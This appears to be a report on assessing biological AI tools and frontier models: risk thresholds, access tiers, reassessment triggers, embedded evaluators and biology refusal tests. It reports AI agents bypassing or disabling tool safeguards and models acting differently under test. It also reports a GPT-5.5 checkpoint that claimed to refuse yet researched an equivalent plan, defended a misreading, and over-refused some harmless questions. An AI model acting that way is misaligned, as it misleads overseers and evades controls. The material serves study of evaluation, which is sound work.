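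Real projects have more than two steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a typical chain from a person's intention to an idea, then to biological data such as a genome, and then to a living organism that somebody has to grow and test. An evaluator who scores only the step that a tool performs will tend to overrate the tool if another step is harder. Scoring only the hardest step tends to make the evaluator underrate the tool, because a group could divide the work and may need help with just one part.

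### Linking a threshold to a response

A score is more useful if people have agreed what they will do when it changes. Another RAND paper, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, December 2026), proposes an "if-then" framework that links specific capabilities of biological AI tools to risk thresholds, and each threshold to a policy response. Some responses prepare for capabilities that tools don't have yet. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way, and that current rules can't keep up with new hazardous capabilities in near real time.

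For the invented modification above, a rule might be that if a tool lowers the overall skill needed to 3 or less for any modification with a severity of at least 4, then its developer offers access only through a controlled service. The first version of the tool does not cross this threshold, but the improved version does. Everyone involved could have agreed to the rule before knowing which developer it would affect, when agreement is probably easier.

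If-then thresholds had expert support before the framework came out. RAND and NTI brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the experts strongly supported modular if-then thresholds and wanted specific, measurable indicators rather than broad hypothetical scenarios. They supported the form of the rules but might well disagree about where to set a particular threshold. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, also calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, arguing that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

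RAND uses a similar structure for deciding whether researchers should disclose risky findings. Reviewers score probability and impact on five-point scales, and a five-by-five grid sorts the results into four categories. Each category has its own set of recommendations, so reviewers who agree on the scores have little reason to disagree about what to recommend.

Some responses take a long time to prepare, so work on them has to start before a tool reaches the threshold. Suppose that the best tools gain 10 points on a test every six months, the threshold is 60, and a secure access service takes nine months to build. The best score will rise by 15 points in nine months, so the work has to start by the time it reaches 45. If evaluators run the test only every six months, the work should start after any result above 35, because the score will have passed 45 by the next test. Testing more often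 would let them wait longer before spending money on the service.

If-then rules also cover only the capabilities that their writers thought to include. Pannu and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative, not exhaustive. A set of rules therefore needs a way to handle surprises, such as a standing panel that can order an assessment when a tool does something worrying that no rule mentions.

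### NTI's risk levels

NTI's managed-access framework ties ratings to one particular response, which is a limit on who can use a tool. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, define four risk levels. The level depends mainly on how far the tool has capabilities relevant to misuse, and they adapt their misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index. Three other factors can raise it:

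- the developers trained or tested the model on new experimental data that isn't public
- the model can produce designs that differ greatly from anything in nature
- the model works across many kinds of organism

A lack of data often limits these tools, so data collection can also serve as an early warning. An evaluator who learns that a laboratory is producing a large set of relevant measurements can plan an assessment before anyone trains a model on them.

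| Risk level | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

From level 2 upwards, access through a hosted service requires the same checks as access to a full model one level lower, because the developer can watch how people use a hosted model.

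Higher levels require more thorough checks on users. At level 2, a developer can check an email address automatically and confirm that the user belongs to a relevant institution. Level 3 requires stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or a government document, and evidence that the user is part of the scientific community. At level 4, somebody also has to verify the project, for example by reviewing its funding documents or contacting a colleague. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that developers would need extra resources and ongoing support to make these checks. A small laboratory may therefore have a reason to rate its own tool at level 2.

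A tool's availability affects its rating in the Global Risk Index, whereas the NTI framework uses the rating to determine how available the tool should be. If someone leaked the weights of a level 4 tool, it would stay at level 4 under the NTI framework, but the limits on access would no longer work. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a tool is today needs the index's approach, while a developer deciding how to release one needs NTI's.

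Raising a model's level may also come too late. For example, Carter and Butchello assign level 2 to a biological foundation model that covers many forms of life but hasn't been validated in experiments. Successful experiments with its designs might justify a higher level. By then, many users could have the full model, and the suggested level 2 licence lets them share it with other legitimate users. The licences for levels 3 and 4 forbid further sharing. If a developer thinks a tool may soon move up a level, starting with a hosted service would be safer.

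Carter and Butchello say there is no established best practice for assigning levels. Their framework is a guide for developers who can't get a full risk assessment. Two developers could reasonably put the same tool at different levels.

### Four reasons to revise a rating

A rating can become wrong for four reasons, and each one calls for a different piece of work.

| What changed | Example | What to re-score |
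|---|---|---|
| The tool | Its developers train it on new data | What it can do, and the skill that its users need |
| Access to the tool | Its developers publish the weights | Who can use or modify it |
| Other technology | An AI agent becomes able to run it | The skill needed, for every tool that the agent can run |
| The assessment method | Evaluators adopt a new scale | A sample of tools, using both methods |

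Changes to the tool itself are the easiest to notice if its developers announce new versions. A new version doesn't always have new capabilities, so an evaluator could run a quick test first and repeat the full assessment only if the result has changed. A version that somebody else has trained further on new data should get the same quick test.

A change in access doesn't change a model's abilities, so evaluators don't need to repeat expensive capability tests when a developer opens a hosted tool to the public, provided the earlier tests covered the full model. If the evaluators tested only the hosted service with its filters on, their results don't show what people can do with the weights.

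The main change in other technology is that AI agents can increasingly operate the tools. In its July 2026 brief on such agents, the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either alone. In a RAND-style assessment, an agent that makes a tool easier to operate lowers the skill score. The brief also describes how agents could raise the ceiling of harm by coordinating several tools to design something that even an expert couldn't have designed before. The evaluator would then have to add this new, more severe modification to the assessment.

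Agents may also weaken limits on access. The Frontier Model Forum expects that they may become able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or to restore abilities that developers filtered out. It also cites experiments suggesting that an agent may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside an individual tool. A tool that its developers share only with verified users could therefore keep its high rating even as the restriction became less effective at preventing misuse.

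The brief recommends testing agents and tools in combination, but evaluators can't test every combination. Five leading agents and the 57 finalists of the Global Risk Index would make 285 pairs, or 7,980 combinations if each agent used two tools together. Evaluators could instead choose ten tools that differ in how hard they are to operate, and try every new agent on those ten. If an agent made the harder tools easy to use, evaluators would lower the skill scores of similar tools and then test the most worrying combinations directly.

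It helps to record the reason for each revision. If ten tools move up a level in a year, but seven of them do so because evaluators adopted a stricter scale, the danger from the tools has grown much less than it would appear from the total.

### Comparing old and new methods

A change in the scoring method can look like a change in the tools. Suppose evaluators gave the top rating to 15 of 60 tools (25%) last year. This year they use a new method on 60 newer tools and give the top rating to 24 (40%). The newer tools may be more dangerous, or the new method may give the top rating more readily, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

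To find out, the evaluators need to rate some tools with both methods, which is called an overlap set. They could pick 30 of last year's tools at random and rate them again with the new method. If 12 of the 30 (also 40%) get the top rating, the apparent rise is probably due to the change in method. If only 7 or 8 do, the newer tools probably are more dangerous. A sample of 30 would still miss a small difference.

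The comparison works only if nothing else has changed. Evaluators have to use the same version of each tool and the same assumptions about which AI agents are available, and they shouldn't see the old ratings while they work. Old versions with open weights are easy to keep. A company may withdraw the old version of a hosted model, so evaluators should arrange continued access before they need it.

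An overlap set also shows whether a threshold has to move, for instance because most tools that scored 3 under the old method score 4 under the new one. To convert individual scores this way, the set needs tools from every level, with extra ones near the threshold. For a scale with four or five levels, a simple table of old ratings against new ones shows most of the important differences, though testing specialists also have statistical methods for linking two sets of scores.

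New evidence can also change a rating when the method stays the same. If a laboratory shows that an old tool's designs work, the tool was already that capable, and its earlier rating was too low. The evaluators should correct the earlier rating as well as the current one. Otherwise the tool will appear to have improved, and anyone using the ratings to measure the pace of progress will misjudge it.

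### Vague thresholds, disagreement and false precision

Critics can point out that nobody knows where to set the thresholds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* warned against making assessments compulsory if they lack theoretical validity or rigour, and a precise threshold can't make up for a poor test. Pannu and colleagues give an early example from Anthropic, whose threshold appeared to be a 25% gain in accuracy on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. Anthropic hadn't published the questions, so outsiders couldn't judge what a gain of that size meant.

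An inconclusive test result can still justify a small precaution. Suppose a rule applies to tools whose designs work at least 20% of the time, and evaluators make 100 harmless designs to check a tool. If 22 work, the tool's true success rate could plausibly be from 15% to 31%, so the result doesn't show whether the tool has crossed the threshold. The evaluators could set a separate cutoff for each of two responses. Thirteen successes might be enough to delay release for a closer look, because a true rate of 20% would still be plausible. Before imposing lasting limits on access, they could require 28 successes, the number needed to be reasonably confident that the true rate is above 20%.

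Pannu and colleagues add that measurement would be useful even if most tools had none of the listed capabilities, because biosecurity experts would learn that those tools need less attention. They also want developers and policymakers to update thresholds regularly as results come in. Announcing the date of the next revision in advance would make a provisional threshold less of a problem.

Hattab (2026) argues in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* that biological models lower the barriers to misuse, but says that experts still disagree about the size and practical importance of the effect. Scores may also rest on the opinions of too narrow a group. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) demonstrate a repeatable RAND method for judging how maturing technologies could increase biosecurity risks, and suggest that future work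 should draw on a wider range of experts.

Disagreement about a score doesn't always matter for the decision. If the threshold is a skill level of 3 or lower, and five experts rate the skill needed with the improved tool as 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, four of the five agree that the tool crosses it. When experts do divide at the threshold, asking for numbers can help explain why. GovAI argues that a quantitative approach better reflects overall uncertainty and highlights the core premises on which experts differ. For example, two experts may agree about the design tool and disagree only about how hard the laboratory work is, which somebody could then test.

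The objection about false precision is harder to answer, because people tend to treat scores as quantities. Suppose that 100 people in the world have level 5 skill, 1,000 have at least level 4, and 50,000 have at least level 3. The first version of the design tool would then enable 900 more people to make the modification, and the improved version would add another 49,000. Both changes appear on the scale as a one-level drop in the overall skill needed.

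Multiplying scores makes this worse. If an evaluator multiplied severity by the reduction in skill, a modification with severity 4 and a one-level reduction would score the same as one with severity 1 and a four-level reduction, though most people would worry far more about the first. A rule that sets a separate limit for each score avoids the multiplication, because evaluators only need to put cases in the right order. Publishing the separate scores, with the range of expert opinion for each, would also show readers how close a tool came to the threshold and how much the experts disagreed.

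## Frontier developers' rules for repeating an assessment

A threshold is useful only if somebody checks whether a model has crossed it. Leading AI companies often change their general-purpose models, so several have written rules for when a change is big enough to need a new assessment.

Anthropic's rules are the easiest to track over time, because the company keeps old versions online and notes what it changed. The rules are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023.

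### Anthropic's triggers of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic set two reassessment triggers, which the change notes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describe as "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or better prompting. Either trigger was enough, and Anthropic measured both from the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both triggers, and they applied until February 2026.

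Effective compute is the amount of training compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with its older methods. It grows as follows:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

A model trained with three times the compute and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. Effective compute therefore includes efficiency gains, which legal compute thresholds leave out. But developers can't calculate efficiency from power use, so they have to estimate it from the model's test results.

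In the following invented series, a company fully assesses a model on 1 January and then makes four releases. It fine-tunes its models throughout the year. Compute and efficiency are given as multiples of the January model's.

| Release | Compute × efficiency | Growth since last full assessment | Months since then | Full assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5× | 2 | No |
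| May | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3× | 4 | No |
| July | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 3.6× | 6 | Yes, because of time |
| October | 6 × 2.5 = 15 | 4.2× | 3 | Yes, because of compute |

The October figure is 4.2 (15 ÷ 3.6) because the July model had become the new starting point. The starting point matters because if the company compared each release only with the one before, it could double its effective compute four times in a row, to 16 times the original, without ever meeting the compute trigger.

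Any average can hide a large improvement at a single task. The May release gets no full assessment because its effective compute has only tripled, but it may have improved much more than that at one dangerous task.

Whether a fourfold rise in effective compute or the six-month trigger comes first depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute over a year as an example of ordinary progress, and 81-fold growth as an example of doubled progress. At the ordinary rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month trigger comes first. At the doubled rate, it takes less than four months, so the compute trigger comes first.

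### Why Anthropic dropped them

The 2023 policy was stricter. It called for an assessment every three months and a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and the capability that would require stronger safeguards. A model with four times the effective compute of the tested one would then still be short of that threshold by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4), so the next test would come before a model reached it.

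Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to show the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is a reasonable trade, since a rushed test may fail to bring out what a model can do. But without a reliable buffer, the fourfold trigger no longer gave much assurance that Anthropic would test in time.

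In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy later that month.

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The original policy had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers to require a strong argument about risk. The change notes give no separate reason for dropping the two triggers.

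### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Two parts of it concern reassessment.

Anthropic's regular assessment is a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models, along with internal models that it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, at least for risks from misalignment or automated research. The company may analyse similar models together. It can also set the report's cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could be left out of the reports for about seven months.

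The other part is an off-cycle analysis of a single model. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

If Risk Reports came out in January and July, the March and May releases in the invented series would go into the July report. The July release might have to wait until January. The October release would probably need its own analysis at launch, but the policy gives no number, so Anthropic would have to decide. The comparison also resets whenever Anthropic publishes a risk analysis of a new model, such as in a system card, so a run of small improvements might never require an off-cycle analysis. The regular report would cover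 their combined effect.

Reporting on the whole company can capture changes in risk that a developer could miss if it waited for a model to improve. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems. Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three models carried out during internal tests. The same report described two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, one of which staff were already using heavily.

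The August report also disclosed a failure that no capability test would have found. Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company downgraded a verdict from its February report. The model's abilities were the same with the filters on or off, so a trigger based on effective compute would not have prompted a new assessment.

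### Who decides that a trigger has been met

A rule based on judgement has a weakness in that the developer makes the judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty and called it plausible that the company exceeded that factor overall. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

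METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have been unlikely to notice how close the models were to that threshold.

Frequent reporting also does not guarantee good reports. METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because its sample was small and because of how its questions were framed.

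Any interval measured in months also allows more progress between assessments if models start improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the rate, models improve as much in six months as they previously did in a year. To keep the same amount of progress between tests, a developer would have to cut a six-month interval to three months, the rushed schedule that Anthropic abandoned in 2024.

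### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) uses two stages of tests. The first is automated, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. OpenAI can then check the result with more expensive "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The framework applies to new frontier models, smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, and significant changes in access, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Anthropic's 2024 triggers did not include changes in access.

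Once every new flagship model reaches the indicator score, the first stage no longer helps OpenAI choose which models to investigate in depth. OpenAI must then either investigate all of them or assume they have the capability and concentrate on safeguards.

Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction as Anthropic. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company also sets alert thresholds below the capability level it worries about. These serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer, and they also depend on tests that can predict how far a model is from that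 level.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework, before its 2026 rewrite, scored highest at 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. One recurring problem was wording such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its promise. A fourfold trigger is crude, but an outsider with the right data could check whether a company had followed it.

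The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for reassessment both on a schedule and after certain events. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of models that pose systemic risk can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, and must update it if it has reason to think that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of more training, new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were less valid than they seemed. If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

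For its most capable models, the signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A "similarly safe or safer" model also doesn't need independent external evaluators.

A model qualifies only if its scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, and no known difference between the two models suggests a greater risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is usually easy when it is the developer's own earlier model and much harder when it is a competitor's. The provision could remove most of the repeated work for a company with many minor releases.

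### Comparing a new model with public ones

Developers of open-weight models sometimes use a similar shortcut by comparing a new model with ones anybody can already download. Meta did this for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that writes and analyses software. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared it with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b.

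| Cybersecurity test | Code World Model | The three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 63.6% | 61.4–70.5% |
| Professional hacking challenges (40) | 10 passed | 7–11 passed |
| Practice machines to break into (10) | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks exploiting flaws in programs (12) | 1 passed | 1–2 passed |

The biology and chemistry results were similar, with Code World Model at or below the level of the other models overall. Meta concluded that the model did not add to existing frontier risks, and released the weights.

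The argument is sound but limited. A criminal who can download gpt-oss-120b today gains little from another model that is no better at hacking. Meta also avoided having to define a dangerous score in absolute terms, which nobody knows how to do well. The comparison takes far less effort than an uplift trial, so a developer could repeat it for every release.

But the comparison shows only that the new model is not much more dangerous than the three others. If they were already dangerous, so is this one. The tests are also too small to rule out a modest difference. Passing 10 challenges out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%. No model broke into any of the ten practice machines, so the final result on that test can't rank them, although the steps they completed along the way give some information. Meta lists other limits, including that the models had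 only basic tools and that none of the tests reproduced a real company network.

Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what happens if somebody fine-tunes Code World Model for harm. This is a serious omission for a model with open weights. An attacker could fine-tune the other three models too, so what matters is whether Code World Model improves more than they do, which equal scores before fine-tuning don't show. Its size could also matter. Code World Model is a fifteenth the size of Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, so it can run on much cheaper hardware, and more people could use the same ability.

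The larger concern is that small increases can add up if every developer uses this argument. Suppose the best open model passes 25% of a set of hacking challenges. Small differences are hard to measure, so evaluators treat a new model as equal if it scores within 5 percentage points. Ten developers in turn release models that each score 4 points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully report no meaningful increase over what was already available, but the pass rate has risen to 65%.

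A strict rule of "no higher than the best public model" would prevent this gradual rise only if every developer followed it. If one developer released a far more capable open model, the baseline would rise permanently, and every later model up to the new level would pass. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

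One remedy is to keep an old baseline alongside the current one. In the example, a comparison with the first model would have shown a rise of 8 points by the second release, which is already beyond the margin. Anthropic does something like this for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its threshold compares what a team could do using the model with what it could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. The EU Code instead requires that a reference model either has gone through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. That limits long chains of comparisons, but it still allows models from before July 2025 as references, and these may never have had a thorough assessment.

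Anthropic's policy also allows arguments based on what competitors' models already make possible, with two conditions. The company must say so if it thinks the absolute risk is significant. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the Risk Report. The baseline can still move, but someone outside the product teams is responsible for noticing when it does.

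### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these rules concern when to test, but in late 2026 two companies also began to change who assesses models and where. Until then, external evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, says that final testing could not have caught some recent incidents because they arose much earlier in development.

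METR had already tried a schedule that did not depend on releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise so it could be repeated periodically.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions of some sensitive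 material.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, published three weeks later, shows what those terms can mean in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

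OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both pilots are narrower in scope than an employee's access would allow. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the developer's controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

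Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of the promise. The programme may still move closer to what Altman promised.

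Evaluators inside a company could fix several faults of scheduled testing. They can examine a model that staff are using before the public gets it. They might notice that somebody has switched off a filter, and noticing this could have shortened the 11-month gap at Anthropic. They can also say that a trigger has been met when the company thinks otherwise, as METR nearly did over the early-warning threshold. Access to private documents mattered more for this than any new test.

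The shortage of skilled people remains. METR's study of one question at one company took roughly 28 person-weeks. A six-week pilot also doesn't cover a model that the company trains in the seventh week unless the evaluators return, and they would then need to be able to compare the new results with the old ones. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

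Embedded evaluators cannot stop a release. They depend on publicity, and the company decides what to redact. It can also choose not to renew a voluntary arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators, which would prevent companies from quietly ending the arrangement. Such a law would still do little about open-weight models after their release, or about biological AI tools from university laboratories that have no place for an embedded evaluator.

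The work announced so far also concentrates on how models behave and how fast AI research is accelerating. Apollo's four months of work and Transluce's six weeks will not show whether a new model can help somebody make a pathogen. To find that out, developers still need specialists such as SecureBio, which Anthropic also lists among its evaluators, to test the model's knowledge of biology before release.

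## SecureBio and government institutes: broad tests and deep tests

Outside evaluators have to divide their time between many developers' models. SecureBio, a non-profit based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs automated biology tests on dozens of general-purpose models and reserves its experts' time for a few. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also combine quick tests with slower ones.

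### Question sets, agents and experts

SecureBio's cheapest tests are static, meaning the model answers a fixed set of questions. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. Agentic tests cost more because the model has to carry out a task with software tools. ABC-Bench has three such tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. ABLE has nine, which follow a protein design project from the first plan to the choice of final designs. The most expensive work is a pre-release assessment, in which SecureBio runs both kinds of test on a model and its biologists question it for hours.

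*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes an effort to test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology. A static score measures only knowledge. Agentic tests and long conversations are closer to what someone planning an attack would do, but their results are messier, as SecureBio's study of GPT-5.5 shows.

### A week with GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The filters that normally block dangerous biology requests were off, but the model itself could still refuse. SecureBio ran the static tests only on the later checkpoint.

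| Static test | What it covers | Score | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None that SecureBio had tested |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
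| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a few experts have | 53.2% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who answered only two of the World Class Bio questions. Its virology score is below the 57.4% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's set-up may have differed from SecureBio's, so the two scores aren't enough to rank the models on virology.

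The agentic results were less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and did better than the median expert, but it set no records and sometimes made simple mistakes, such as indentation errors in its code. On ABLE, it refused so often that it produced few usable runs. After allowing for the refusals, SecureBio judged the checkpoint on a par with other leading models.

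It is hard to adjust scores fairly for refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer, its score would be below 10%, although it did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Scoring only those questions could overstate its ability, because they may be easier than the ones it refused. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models answered, but very few would remain.

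In every run of ABLE's planning task, the checkpoint said it would not help, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original. SecureBio found this problem by reading the transcripts, because an automatic count of refusals would have recorded these runs as safe.

Three biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. They found that the models usually discussed concepts but withheld practical details, which probably limits novices more than experienced scientists. One expert gave the later checkpoint a research aim and a list of samples, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those in a real, unpublished study. A fixed set of questions would have missed this ability. The experts also caught the model misreading a paper and defending the mistake until they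 pointed it out.

SecureBio didn't systematically test jailbreaks, so it couldn't say whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user. It concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts remained a critical concern.

An outside group can't freely choose which unreleased models to examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that access varies by developer, that developers often define the scope of the tests, and that they don't have to act on the findings. The models that most need a pre-release assessment may therefore belong to developers who never ask for one.

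### BioTIER: refusals on 52 models

Testers don't need a developer's permission to test models that are already public. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers, asking each question ten times. This produced about 280,000 responses, too many for experts to read, so three small language models graded most of them by majority vote. All three agreed about 96% of the time.

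BioTIER measures whether a model refuses to answer questions, not whether its answers are correct. Fifteen experts wrote the questions. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some cover topics close to the dangerous ones.

Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistakes were mostly on borderline topics.

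To decide which models to assess in detail first, an evaluator needs a capability score as well as a refusal rate. Suppose one model answers 95% of dangerous questions and gets a quarter of those answers right, while another answers only a third but gets 80% of those right. The first answers about 24% of all the questions correctly and the second about 27%, so the more cautious model is slightly more useful to an attacker. For a model with open weights, the capability score should count for much more than the refusal rate, because users can remove the refusals.

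BioTIER is more informative about change. On 2 July 2026, only weeks after the original runs, Marshall and colleagues re-ran the test with one leading model from each of four developers.

| Share of dangerous questions refused | Original run | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none of its earlier refusals had. None of the four models had a new name or version number, so an evaluator who waited for new releases would have missed all three changes. Since three of the four results moved by 12 points or more, some of the scores for other hosted models in the original set are probably out of date too. Open-weight models don't need the same re-runs, because a downloaded copy changes only if its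 user alters it.

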